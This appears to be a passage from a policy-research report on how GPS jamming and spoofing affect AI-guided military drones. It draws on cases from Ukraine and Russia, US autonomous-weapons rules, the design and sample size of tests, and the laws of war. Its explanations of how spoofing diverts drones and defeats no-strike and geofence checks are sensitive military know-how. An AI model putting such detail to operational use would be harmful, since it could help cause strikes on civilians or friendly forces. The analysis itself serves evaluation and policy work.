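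Jamming raises a similar problem when the drones continue on inertial navigation. With the accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² from the earlier example, the position error passes 42 metres after about 92 seconds. The observation filter could use an error limit that grows over time, taken from the navigation filter's estimate of its uncertainty. After five minutes the limit would be 450 metres, and any neighbour reported within about 900 metres might be in the same place as the drone. The policy would then receive observations showing many imminent collisions, whatever the real traffic. Observation filtering can therefore work only while the possible error is small compared with the distance between the drones. In a long outage, they would need a new source of position before the error grew too large.

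## What jamming has done to AI-equipped drones in Ukraine

Researchers have tested retraining and filtering mostly in simulation. In Ukraine, drones with AI software have faced real jamming since 2022, and several makers have had to change how their aircraft find their position. Much has been published about this, but the evidence is limited. Ukraine's armed forces won't discuss how well foreign equipment works, citing state secrecy laws, so most of the information comes from companies that sell drones, leaked documents and soldiers who spoke to reporters.

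By October 2024 Ukraine was losing at least 10,000 drones a month to electronic warfare, according to the Wall Street Journal report *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine* (Somerville, 2024). "Electronic warfare" covers jamming of both satellite navigation and the operator's radio link. Many accounts don't separate the two, although only jamming of satellite navigation deprives a drone of its position.

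### Anduril's Ghost and Altius

The Ghost, a reconnaissance drone shaped like a small helicopter, is the clearest example of failure under satellite jamming. Its maker, the US company Anduril, sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the first model performed badly against Russian electronic warfare. One source with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt a flight plan.

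Anduril accepts much of this. Its spokesperson told Reuters that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that an updated model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 with the problems addressed. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises a longer reply from the company. Anduril admits there that its Ghost and Altius drones struggled early in the war, when electronic warfare limited many drones to hit rates of 10% to 15%, but says the Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests against electronic warfare. The Ukrainian forces declined to comment, so Anduril is the only source for the claimed improvement.

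An Anduril Ghost X drone spun out of control and crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril traced the crash to a rotor fault, so it is not evidence about jamming.

The Altius is a winged drone for surveillance or attack. Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023, and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed that they had failed there. According to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, front-line soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024. A secondary account, razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*, attributes the failures to Russian electronic warfare and says the drones often lost communications. This suggests that jamming disrupted the operator's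 link, although it could have cut off satellite navigation at the same time.

Anduril maintains that its drones have been effective against many valuable targets. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract for more of them, and its defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy had received the drones and was satisfied. The navy wanted the Altius for the Black Sea, where the task and the jamming may differ from those on land, so its approval does not show that Anduril solved the problem that had led the SBU to give up the drone.

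### Shield AI's V-BAT

The best-documented success is the V-BAT, a surveillance aircraft about nine feet tall that takes off vertically and can stay up for 12 hours. The American company Shield AI donated equipment to Ukraine for testing, and its chief technology officer, Nathan Michael, later conceded that the first V-BATs could not operate where an enemy jammed GPS or communications. Those aircraft did not carry Hivemind, the company's autonomy software, which engineers needed about eight months to add, according to the Fortune article *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025). Hivemind combines readings from onboard sensors into a model of the surroundings and uses it to plan a route. Somerville adds that Hivemind relies on internal maps when radio and GPS are unavailable.

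In June 2024 Ukrainian testers flew the new version for two days at a range west of Kyiv, with seven jammers running at full power. It stayed in the air, according to the testers and a Ukrainian military document. In Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW*, Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, said the aircraft came within 1,000 metres of the jammers without being affected. An ordinary satellite navigation receiver that close to a jammer would give no position.

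Staying in the air is a weak measure of navigation, though, because a drone can fly steadily while its estimated position drifts. Tseng recalled that sceptical NATO and American officials pointed out that every drone had failed this kind of test, and asked for a trial against the enemy.

That trial took place in August 2024 near Dnipro. The V-BAT flew more than 60 miles through airspace where GPS and most radios did not work, found a Russian air-defence system and reported it to Ukrainian forces, who hit it with a rocket. This is better evidence than the range test, because an error in the drone's own position carries over to any location it reports. The drone must have kept at least one working link to report the target, so the flight did not test the loss of satellite navigation and all communications together. Most of the detail comes from Tseng, but Ukrainian documents that Mathews reviewed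 record both tests as successful.

Shield AI then sent more than 16 V-BATs to Ukraine. The company counted more than 35 missions there in 2025, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Surpasses 130 V-BAT Sorties in Ukraine* gives a higher figure, perhaps because one mission can take several flights. The aircraft was still in use over the Black Sea in March 2026, according to CBS News' *American-made technology guiding Ukraine's strikes into Russia*. Its long service suggests the V-BAT copes with jamming reasonably well, but flight counts don't show how often it lost track of its position.

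The V-BAT's general reliability is in dispute. *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a Reuters investigation by Jeans published in June 2026, reported that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet had crashed during testing or training in 18 months. Shield AI replied that its customers had had only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025. The investigation does not attribute the crashes to jamming.

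Jacob Miller, a former product manager, claims in a whistleblower complaint that Shield AI told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. He also claims the company altered crash reports and used the altered data to win contracts, including with Ukraine. Shield AI says his claims lack merit. If he is right, the company's statements about what the aircraft does by itself are unreliable. His claims would cast less doubt on the 2024 range test, because Ukrainian testers confirmed the result themselves.

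### Helsing's HX-2

In 2024, the Munich company Helsing agreed to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1s, a simple attack drone, and later switched to the more advanced HX-2. Early in 2026, two sets of leaked figures made the HX-2 look like a failure.

Bloomberg published the first account, which Kyiv Post relayed. According to a November 2025 presentation by German defence ministry officials, only 25% of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests. Both models also lacked the components for three promised AI functions, including mid-flight guidance. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult.

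The second set appeared in the German newspaper Die Welt. The HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document sent to the ministry and described in Militarnyi's *WELT*. The reasons for the misses included an unstable video link, and most were unrelated to Russian air defences.

Helsing denied the high rate of launch failures and said it was unaware of the presentation. A ministry spokeswoman said the leadership had neither reviewed nor approved it. Helsing also said that a unit had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones after testing the HX-2, and that the drone had a hit rate close to 100% in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Five hits in fourteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, and are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 13% and 65%. Even 65% is far below 100%, but the two figures could both be correct because conditions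 at the front are so different from those in a peacetime trial.

We can learn little about satellite denial from either set of figures. A drone that never leaves the catapult cannot lose its position in flight, and a bad video link affects the operator's view of the flight, not the drone's navigation. If the components for the AI functions were missing, the tests did not test AI navigation either.

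Reporters from the German broadcaster DW joined a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk for a test flight in March 2026 (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The motor failed to start on the first attempt, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It took off on the second attempt, but clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating and the crew aborted the test. This suggests that navigation depended on a view of the ground, though it is unclear whether the pilot or the software needed it. On the crew's next deployment, in better weather, the drone hit a truck.

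The crew's commander told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. He did not say whether he meant the radio link or satellite navigation. Helsing, the drone's maker, said that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was still adapting them to Russia's changing electronic warfare.

The HX-2's reputation has improved since. In October 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported rising demand among Ukrainian units. The cause was again communications. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* attributes the demand to the HX-2's protected link and to speed restrictions on Starlink, a satellite internet service that carries data for other drones. It also questions whether Helsing can build enough HX-2s.

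The HX-2 completed live-warhead trials at Meppen in Germany in mid-November, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The German army's firm orders so far cover only qualification. Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that Germany's procurement office expects first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year. A live-warhead trial mainly tests the munition, so success there is not evidence that the drone resists jamming.

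### Cameras and magnetometers on Russia's Gerans

Ukraine also jams Russian drones, and Russia's response is easier to follow because Ukraine examines captured drones and publishes its findings. Russia's Geran long-range attack drones began as a version of the Iranian Shahed and normally fly a programmed route using satellite and inertial navigation.

In late September 2026, a monitoring channel claimed that the new Geran-5 could steer by images of the ground. Zoria (2026), in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*, noted that Ukrainian officials had not confirmed this. On 5 October, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, confirmed the claim and described an image-matching system called Susanin on the upgraded Geran-4 and a new version of the Geran-5, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. Susanin compares camera images with stored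 pictures of the route. Similar technology had already appeared on smaller Russian drones, including the V2U.

Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that electronic warfare does not affect a drone flying by terrain images. That is true of satellite jamming, but the method has other weaknesses. *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) lists fog, heavy rain and darkness, along with water, snowfields and steppe, where there is little to match. New buildings or floods can also make the stored images outdated. When the system finds no match at a planned checkpoint, the drone continues on inertial navigation to the next one. The drone, which is already in use, has much the same ordered fallback that the Belfer Center proposed.

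Image matching was very unreliable in the low flights at Erding, but a Geran-5 can climb to 6 kilometres, where the ground looks much more like a satellite picture.

Darkness may protect Ukraine less than that list of weaknesses suggests. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports an October warning from an adviser to the president that Ukraine might have to turn off road and highway lights if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night. The drones could presumably use lit roads as landmarks.

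Katola reported at the end of October, in *Ukraine finds Russia’s Geran drones fitted with a compass* (2026), that investigators had also found magnetometers on Geran drones. On the Geran-4, the magnetometer works with the inertial unit and reduces the drift of its gyroscopes, according to h.ua's *Росія розробляє оптичну та магнітну навігацію для дронів і ракет* (2026). A magnetometer greatly reduced the position error in Woodman's tests, but it only limits the error in orientation, so position still drifts. At the start of December 2026, Russia was still studying magnetic navigation, which matches the Earth's magnetic field to a map and requires a lot of survey data.

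Captured equipment shows what a drone carried, but not how well that equipment worked. The claim that Susanin is accurate to within a few metres comes from Russian sources. Beskrestnov still takes the trend seriously and expects cheap cruise missiles to use optical navigation on a large scale in 2027.

### How far Ukrainian drones navigate by themselves

Most Ukrainian drones still have a human pilot for most of the flight. In June 2026 the Norwegian engineering weekly Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) that soldiers flew the drones manually while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight. The Ukrainian TFL-1 module, for example, can continue without the data link once a human has chosen the target, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Full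 autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily, according to Valle (2026).

These modules mainly solve link jamming over the final stretch. A drone that flies 200 kilometres also needs a way to find its position along the rest of the route.

The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone, flies that far, and Ukraine uses it in large numbers. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported in September that, according to a defence source who spoke to Janes, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, or about 110 a day. Janes describes AI for optical tracking, which is not the same as navigation. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the Hornet can also "apparently" pilot itself once it is over occupied territory. If that is right, software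 is steering thousands of long flights, but the article doesn't explain how the drone determines its position.

Shield AI is working with a Ukrainian company to put its Hivemind autonomy system on Ukrainian drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones to Receive Shield AI’s Cutting-Edge Hivemind Autonomy System*.

Other long-range drones evidently still depend on satellites, because Russia can send them off course with false signals. In May 2026 a drone struck an oil depot in Latvia, a NATO jet shot down another over Estonia, and a third forced people in Vilnius into shelters. Livingstone (2026) reports in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* that most of the drones that entered Baltic airspace over the previous few months were Ukrainian ones that Russia had diverted. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May, up from three at the start of 2025, and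 they can reach up to 450 kilometres.

Spoofing is also the biggest gap in the V-BAT's public record. The accounts of its 2024 tests mention only jammers, and a drone that can fly through jamming may still be misled by false signals.

### Why the war does not measure retraining

The cases show that jamming can defeat a drone designed around GPS, as it did the first Ghosts and V-BATs. Makers and armies have responded with new sensors, stored maps and new software. But the cases provide little evidence of how much of the lost performance a learned policy could recover by retraining.

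Measuring that would take a comparison with retraining, like the one Sur and colleagues made in StarCraft II. The closest case is the V-BAT, because an early version failed under jamming and a later one passed. But between the two versions, Shield AI added both a new autonomy system and new ways to navigate, so the improvement could have come entirely from better position information, as it did in Partsey and colleagues' indoor robot tests. It is also unclear whether a learned policy steered either version. Hivemind plans routes with AI, but an engineer-written planner with learned modules could also do that.

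Susanin supplies a position to the Geran, a drone that follows a programmed route. Russia therefore appears to have replaced the drone's source of position and left the rest of its control system much as it was, which doesn't require a learned policy.

Drone makers may be retraining their neural networks in response to jamming without leaving much public evidence. An investigator can find a new camera in a drone's wreckage, and a company has every reason to advertise one. But new weights in a neural network look the same from the outside as old ones, and the maker may have good reasons to keep its training methods secret. Anduril says that its engineers in Ukraine push software updates in response to jamming, and some of those updates could include retrained networks.

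## Testing and approving learned controllers for jammed areas

An army needs to know before a war how a learned policy behaves under jamming, so it has to decide beforehand which tests the policy must pass. The United States has published detailed rules that require tests against an enemy who interferes, but they don't specify the interference or the number of flights.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

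The U.S. Department of Defense sets out the main rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Testing must give confidence that both kinds work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

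The directive doesn't mention satellite navigation. Its glossary lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, as the 2012 version did, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The directive also requires developers to make weapons with AI resilient to spoofing. But "jamming" could refer to the operator's radio link, and "spoofing" could mean fooling an image recogniser. A developer could therefore test for both without testing what happens when the weapon loses satellite positioning.

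Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's section on testing. The Pentagon discloses little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how strictly officials apply the review to jamming.

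### A testing manual that excludes reinforcement learning

The U.S. Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out how to test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. It therefore covers a module that recognises objects in a camera image, but not policies that learned from rewards, like those in the StarCraft II and Cranfield experiments.

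An armed drone with such a policy must still meet the directive's requirements. But the directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so neither text covers a reconnaissance drone trained to fly by reinforcement learning. Only the Pentagon's general testing rules apply to it.

Much of the manual would still be useful for these policies. It requires test data that the developers never receive, including erroneous inputs and examples unlike those in training. A missing or false position would fit that description, although the manual's procedures don't mention satellite navigation. The manual also warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models.

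Two U.S. Department of Defense guidebooks cover testing during development: *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is for systems that act with little or no human involvement.

### Retraining an approved weapon

Retraining changes a policy's weights, so it can also change behaviour that the original tests covered. After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires "appropriate" testing of any further change to make sure critical safety features haven't got worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives changes due to machine learning as an example of changes that require new tests. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation for these tests whenever feasible.

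A weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside its earlier approval, for instance because its algorithms or the expected countermeasures have changed substantially. If officials approved a drone assuming satellite navigation would work, and the developer later retrained it for jamming, the drone would probably need a new review because the expected countermeasures had changed. If the first approval already covered jamming, the same retraining might not need one. Developers therefore have a good reason to include jamming in their original application.

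The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. Quick reprogramming is hard to reconcile with thorough retesting. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks and the developer retrains the controller each time, there may be no time for hundreds of flights between versions. A quick retest could miss new problems. It should include flights with a good signal, because retraining can make the controller perform worse on them, as it did in the Cranfield maze.

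The manual requires test plans to state how often developers retrain their models and which earlier tests they must then repeat. It also asks testers to support ways to return to a previous version or a safer mode if a fielded system performs badly.

### Changes in 2026 and allied policies

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public one at the start of December.

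A January 2026 AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). That requirement comes from the directive, and Trump's later order to update the directive implies that the directive was still in force.

A Senate bill in the summer of 2026 would have made some of the directive's testing rules law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Senate panel's text also covered human supervision and fail-safes, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would extend the directive to mission-planning software.

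The Pentagon also wants to field more unmanned systems quickly. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army journal, allied policies use different wording for human control. Britain's 2022 policy statement calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for testing throughout a system's life. Both are much more general than the US directive, and neither sets a test for the loss of satellite navigation.

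### A test with seven conditions

Since the rules leave the details open, each programme has to design its own test. To find out how a group of drones copes with losing satellite navigation, and whether retraining would help, it would need at least these conditions:

| Signal | Policy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Present throughout | Original | Gives the normal success rate |
| Partial denial | Original | Shows whether drones with a position help the others |
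| Total denial from the start | Original | Gives the total loss |
| Total denial from mid-mission | Original | Shows how the policy handles the change and the drift that follows |
| Spoofing with a sudden jump | Original | Tests whether the system notices an obvious fault |
| Spoofing with a slow drag-off | Original | Tests a fault that the navigation filter tends to accept |
| Total denial from the start | Retrained without the signal | Separates information loss from shift loss |

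When tests jam the signal mid-mission, the outages should start at random times and vary in length, since inertial drift makes a long outage much harder than a short one. The signal should return during some flights, because correcting the position estimate can make the drone change course abruptly.

When jamming blocks GPS for only some drones, testers should vary which ones keep the signal, because in one of the StarCraft II battles it didn't help when only the aircraft had GPS.

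Testers should record whether each drone arrived, stopped, crashed or left its permitted area, and whether it warned its operator. A success rate isn't enough because it counts time-outs and crashes alike as failures, and in the Cranfield maze time-outs turned into crashes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical metrics may not match performance in real operations, and recommends that developers work them out with testers and operators from early on.

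Testers also need an independent record of where the drone was, because drift in its position estimate can make a miss look like a success, as in Dutta and colleagues' flights. A second satellite receiver would also fail under live jamming, so the record has to come from something like radar or cameras on the ground.

### The number of flights

Suppose the true success rates in two conditions are *p*₁ and *p*₂. To detect the difference, each condition needs about

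*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In TigerClaw, the win rate was 0.85 under partial denial and 0.73 under total denial. For those two rates,

*n* = 7.85 · (0.1275 + 0.1971) / 0.0144 ≈ 177

Other pairs of win rates from the same experiment need very different numbers:

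| Success rates | Difference | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.68 | 0.29 | 24 |
| 0.85 and 0.73 | 0.12 | 177 |
| 0.97 and 0.94 | 0.03 | 746 |
| 0.87 and 0.85 | 0.02 | 4,722 |

A few dozen flights can thus reveal a collapse in performance, but not a moderate loss. With 177 flights in each of the seven conditions, the test takes 1,239 flights. Even that total is a little low, because with six comparisons the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 30%. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the comparisons raises the number to about 273 flights per condition, or 1,911 in total.

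The retrained comparison also needs several training runs. Suppose the true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If all 177 flights use one retrained policy with a success rate near 85%, the standard error is about 5.7 points, mostly because of the variation between training runs. Dividing the same flights among eight policies lowers it to about 3.2 points. This variation doesn't matter when approving one particular policy, because only the policy that the army will use has to pass.

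Rare but serious failures, such as leaving the permitted area, need a different calculation. If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 flights, which is therefore the number of flights without a failure needed to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If one flight fails, 473 flights are needed in total. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 flights without a failure.

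Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for a weapon that an army uses in large numbers. Ukraine uses about 110 Hornet drones a day, so that rate would mean about one failure a day.

These figures assume that the flights are independent and resemble real missions. Three hundred flights over the same field with the same jammer are closer to one test repeated 300 times. An enemy will also look for interference that works, so a low failure rate against a fixed list of faults is weak evidence that the policy will withstand a fault that isn't on the list. The directive's phrase "adaptive adversaries" suggests a second kind of test, in which a team studies the policy, looks for weak points to attack and reports a list of weaknesses instead of a failure rate.

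### How much simulation can replace

A programme is unlikely to fly nearly 2,000 live missions for every new version of a policy, but a simulator can run that many cheaply. Sur and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated games for each figure. A simulator can also start the denial at thousands of different moments and test the original and retrained policies on the same missions.

The result is only as reliable as the simulator's model of the fault. If the simulator replaces lost coordinates with zeros, 300 simulated flights without a failure are no evidence of how a drone will behave when its filter supplies a drifting estimate. The manual encourages simulation as a complement to live data, for exploring failures safely, but requires testers to check how faithfully the simulator represents the system and its surroundings.

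Testers can include real hardware in the simulation by connecting the drone's receiver by cable to a generator of satellite signals and interference, while a computer simulates the flight. The real receiver and navigation filter then process the interference without the risk of crashing the drone or jamming nearby airliners. This would reveal, for example, that a filter resets to a false position after several seconds, which a simple simulator might leave out. It wouldn't reveal how vibration affects the inertial sensors or whether the camera can recognise the ground.

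Live flights are still necessary for those effects and for checking the simulator's predictions, but a small number gives only a rough check. If the simulator correctly predicts 85% success, the success rate in 30 live flights would typically be within about 13 points of that. Thirty flights could therefore expose a badly wrong simulator but not one that is 5 points too optimistic. Comparing details of each flight, such as the position error after each minute, would also help because every flight then provides many measurements instead of a single success or failure.

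### Safeguards that depend on position

Some of the software meant to limit the damage from a failure relies on the same position estimate as the policy. The drone may compare its coordinates with the boundary of a permitted area. An armed drone may also check the coordinates of a possible target against an onboard list of no-strike locations, such as hospitals. It calculates the target's coordinates from its own position, so any error in its position carries over to the target's.

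Suppose the software blocks attacks within 500 metres of a hospital. With the accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² from the earlier example, inertial drift passes 500 metres after just over five minutes. From then on, the software may calculate that a target next to the hospital is outside the protected zone. A spoofer can produce an error of that size much sooner.

The software can allow for drift by widening the margins, but this quickly shrinks the usable area. If the permitted area is a square 5 kilometres wide and the position error could reach 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes, the drone is certain to be inside it only when its estimated position falls within a central square 1.4 kilometres wide, about 8% of the original area.

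Many drones fly back to their launch point when they lose the operator's radio link, but interference that blocks the link may also block satellite navigation. The return-home routine then starts just when the drone can't find its way home. Spoofing may instead lead the drone to the wrong place. If false signals shift its reported position 3 kilometres north, the drone will land 3 kilometres south of its launch point.

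A time limit is more robust because an onboard clock works without satellites. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and must disarm itself five minutes after its last trusted position, it can travel at most 6 kilometres through the air before disarming, plus any distance the wind carries it. The limit doesn't prevent a mistake within that distance, but it keeps the drone from carrying a live weapon indefinitely.

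The directive requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area to break off or request input from its operator. If jamming has also cut the link to the operator, the weapon can only break off. This rule works when the weapon can detect that its position is unreliable. Spoofing that slowly shifts the weapon's computed position would not trigger the rule unless the weapon also checked its satellite position against another type of source.

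### Predictability and the laws of war

Several rules in the main treaties on the conduct of war make sense only if the people who use a weapon can roughly foresee what it will do, though the treaties don't set a required success rate. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. They may not use weapons that they cannot direct at a specific military target, and those who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies one. Retraining a controller for jamming could count as a modification.

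Jamming is now so common near front lines that a commander can hardly call it unforeseeable. If a drone relies only on a list of coordinates to avoid hitting a hospital, and the commander knows that the enemy spoofs satellite signals in the area, it would be hard to argue that the commander took all feasible precautions. The same drone might be lawful to use against a warship far from any civilian vessel, because a navigation error there is less likely to endanger civilians. Tests under jamming matter legally because they show what the commander could have expected.

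The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict. In UN talks in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. States in those talks are still debating whether existing law is sufficient.

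### Autonomy as a response to jamming

Military arguments for autonomy often start from the radio link, because a remotely piloted drone is of little use once jamming cuts off its pilot. Software that can finish the flight alone could save many of the drones Ukraine loses this way. In 2012, a Pentagon advisory board had already urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

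Supporters can also argue that a weapon that can partly interpret its surroundings is safer than one that only flies to a coordinate. Under spoofing, a conventional satellite-guided weapon may hit whatever is at the wrong location, whereas a weapon with a camera might detect that the intended target isn't there. US policy leaves room for such weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that the policy doesn't require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief.

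Critics draw the opposite conclusion from jamming, because it can cut off both the operator who might notice a mistake and the position data that keeps the weapon in its permitted area. An enemy could exploit this. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how it would prevent manipulation by foreign adversaries seeking to cause friendly fire or harm civilians, and worried that revising the directive in 90 days would leave less time for testing. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) had already called the existing directive an inadequate response to the risks.

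The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of autonomy. A drone can find its way by matching the ground to a map while a human still chooses every target, and a limit on autonomous target selection wouldn't prevent that. Jamming is therefore a reason to make navigation more autonomous, but not by itself a reason to let software choose targets.

If jamming cuts the link before a human has chosen a target, an army must either accept that the drone returns or disarms itself, or let it choose a target alone. The case for letting it choose is weakest where the enemy can also spoof the drone's position, because neither the operator nor the geographic limit could stop a mistake.
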